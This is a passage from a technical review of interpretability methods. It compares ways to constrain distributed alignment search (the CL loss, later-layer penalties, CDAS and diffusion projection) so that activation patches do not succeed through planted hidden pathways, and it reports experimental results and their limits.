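In a harder test, they divided eight of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced one, trained on one group and tested on the other. The CL loss gave higher accuracy than the DAS loss. Over 30 training runs, a larger distance during training predicted lower accuracy on the other group ($R^2$ = 0.73), with accuracy falling about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in distance.

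This is some evidence that lower divergence helps a patch generalise, but the runs also differed in their training loss, which could affect distance and accuracy separately. The regression's errors are also strongly skewed, so a few poor runs may have a large influence. Grant and colleagues say the restricted loss is confined to simple settings and is not specific to harmful divergence.

### Penalising unnatural activity in later layers

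A hidden pathway influences the output through the layers after the patch, so Liu and Chen apply their constraint there. For each later MLP layer $l$, they find the subspace that contains 99% of the variation in natural runs with the counterfactual answer, using at most 256 dimensions. They measure the relative distance $d_l$ of the patched run's activation from this subspace and add the average over the $n$ layers to the DAS loss:

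$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{DAS} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l} d_l, \qquad \lambda = 5.$$

They tested this penalty on GPT-2 small, with patches in layer 2 and planted pathways in layer 4. The table shows results for the gender task, where DAS had relied most heavily on the pathways. Each cell gives the value without the penalty, then with it.

| Search | Pathway | Success rate | Pathway-dominated share of successes |
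|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | silent | 98% → 87% | 98.5% → 4.5% |
| DAS | hijack | 94% → 88% | 100% → 4.7% |
| DAS | distributed | 96% → 89% | 100% → 4.5% |
| restricted DAS | silent | 52.5% → 41% | 100% → 100% |
| restricted DAS | hijack | 66% → 17% | 100% → 100% |
| restricted DAS | distributed | 34.5% → 30% | 100% → 92.3% |

The penalty lowers the success rate of ordinary DAS by 6 to 11 percentage points, but far more patches succeed without relying on the pathways for most of their margin. Their share of all patches rises from at most 1.5% to between 83 and 85%. The model's own mechanism was already available to DAS, and the penalty made it the better solution.

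Restricted DAS must avoid the directions most likely to contain the genuine signal, so the penalty can't steer it towards a good alternative. The penalty removes some of its false successes, but almost all the remaining successes still depend on the planted pathways. The penalty only increases the total loss when activity is unnatural, and a large enough reduction in the DAS loss can offset that increase. Liu and Chen conclude that researchers shouldn't trust successes from restricted subspaces even with the penalty. In practice, we rarely know whether a search at a given site has access to the genuine signal, so a success with the penalty doesn't establish which mechanism produced it.

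The experiment provides little evidence about in-range pathways, in which every neuron stays within its natural range, because none of ordinary DAS's successes in these runs depended mainly on them, even without the penalty. The penalty also doesn't measure how far an activation moves within the natural subspace, so a patch can move much too far along an ordinary direction without being penalized. The gender results come from two random seeds, and Liu and Chen haven't tested the penalty on a larger model.

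### Matching the source run's output

CDAS, a variant of DAS that Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026, constrains the output instead. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Bao and colleagues argue that objectives that maximise the probability of an answer tend to overfit. CDAS trains the patched run to have the same distribution over next tokens as the source run. If $p$ and $q$ are the two distributions and $m$ is their average, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

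$$JS(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{m_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t q_t \log\frac{q_t}{m_t},$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero only if the distributions are identical.

Suppose the source run gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Rome" a probability of 0.2. If a patch raises "Paris" to 0.95, the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.22 to 0.05, so ordinary DAS rewards raising the probability even further. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises from 0 to about 0.027, so CDAS penalizes going above 0.8.

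At the readout, this loss kept the median effect close to the total effect $T$, which largely removed the excess, but it helped much less inside the network. Patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites. Tanyel and Ayvaz still found a working direction at 3,720 of these sites (80%) with CDAS, compared with 93% with cross-entropy.

This is because CDAS uses the output of the whole source prompt as its target, but a single site may carry little or none of the difference between the prompts. Nearly all the effects at these 4,630 sites were smaller than $T$, so a loss that discourages effects above $T$ rarely limited them.

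The source run's output is also the wrong target when the prompts differ in more than the variable of interest. For example, suppose the base prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and in the source prompt Tom and Anna go to the store and Tom gives the drink. The source run outputs "Anna", but if we patch only the position signal, the base run should output "John".

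### Projecting activations back with a diffusion model

Another option is to correct an activation after changing it. Luo and colleagues do this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) for steering, in which researchers alter an activation to influence what a model writes. According to Liu and Chen, the method trains a diffusion model on activations and uses it to project steered activations back onto the distribution it has learned. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. It can represent curved and irregular distributions, which an average or a flat surface can't.

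However, projection changes the intervention. In the disc with centre (4, 4) and radius 2, the nearest point to the patched activation (6, 6) is about (5.41, 5.41), which keeps neither the source's 6 nor the base's 6. Similarly, projecting a combination of Paris and Italy might give Paris and France, or Rome and Italy. The result would be more natural, but the intervention would no longer test what happens when only the city changes.

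This matters less for steering, where the aim is fluent text with the desired property. For claims about mechanisms, Liu and Chen point out that the method, like the distance measures, is based only on the activation at the patched site, not on what later layers do with it.

### Closeness and the natural mechanism

The CL loss and diffusion-based projection both assume that an activation close to natural ones will make the network use its normal mechanism. The four-coordinate network, in which only $u_3$ is silent on all natural inputs, provides a counterexample. Consider two patched activations that are equally close to the average of class A, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0):

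| Activation | $(u_1, u_2, u_3)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.01) | (0.005, 0, 0) | 0.005 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.01) | (0, 0, 0.01) | 0.01 |

Both are only 0.01 from the average, and the network assigns both to class A. But one produces that answer through an ordinary unit, and the other produces it entirely through the hidden pathway. Moving the patched activations closer to the average wouldn't change this until they reached the average, and then the network would give the wrong answer.

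An intervention's closeness to a natural activation is more informative if the natural activation gives the same answer by a wide margin. The class-A activation (0, 1, 1, 0) has a score of 0.5, and moving it by 0.01 can change the score by only a few hundredths, so the movement can't be what produces the answer. In a transformer, the natural activation would also have to give this answer inside the base run, where the other positions keep their base values. We can check this by patching in the whole activation.

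Closeness was also a poor indicator of the planted pathways in language models. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found little relation between an activation's distance at the patched site and how much the resulting answer depended on out-of-range neurons. The average rank correlation was between −0.15 and 0.21, depending on the model and task. But few successes depended on such neurons, so there was little to predict.

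### What a constraint can wrongly exclude

Some good experiments require unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues note that a researcher may want to intervene on the behavioural null space to test whether it affects behaviour. For example, setting $h_1$ to 100 in the three-unit network is a sensible way to check that the output does not depend on that unit.

A strict constraint can also prevent us from separating variables that always occur together. If two variables rise and fall together on every natural input, we can't learn which one the network uses by observing it. We can find out by changing one and holding the other fixed, but no natural input produces the resulting combination. The CL loss therefore has no target for this experiment, and projection would tend to undo the change.

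How much a constraint excludes also depends on which inputs count as natural. A penalty based on a narrow set of prompts, such as the templates of Liu and Chen, could discourage activity that is ordinary on other text. In their agreement task, where DAS had hardly used the planted pathways, the penalty did not clearly reduce successes. Across the three unit-visible families, success rates were 68%, 78% and 86% without the penalty and 78%, 78% and 83% with it, although these figures come from one seed.

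Constraints are less necessary if the claim is only that a subspace can control the output. Liu and Chen accept that unnatural computation may not matter for such a claim, and Grant and colleagues think a large enough set of test interventions will be enough for many practical projects. More tests help show that control is reliable, but as the three-unit network showed, they can't always identify the network's normal mechanism.
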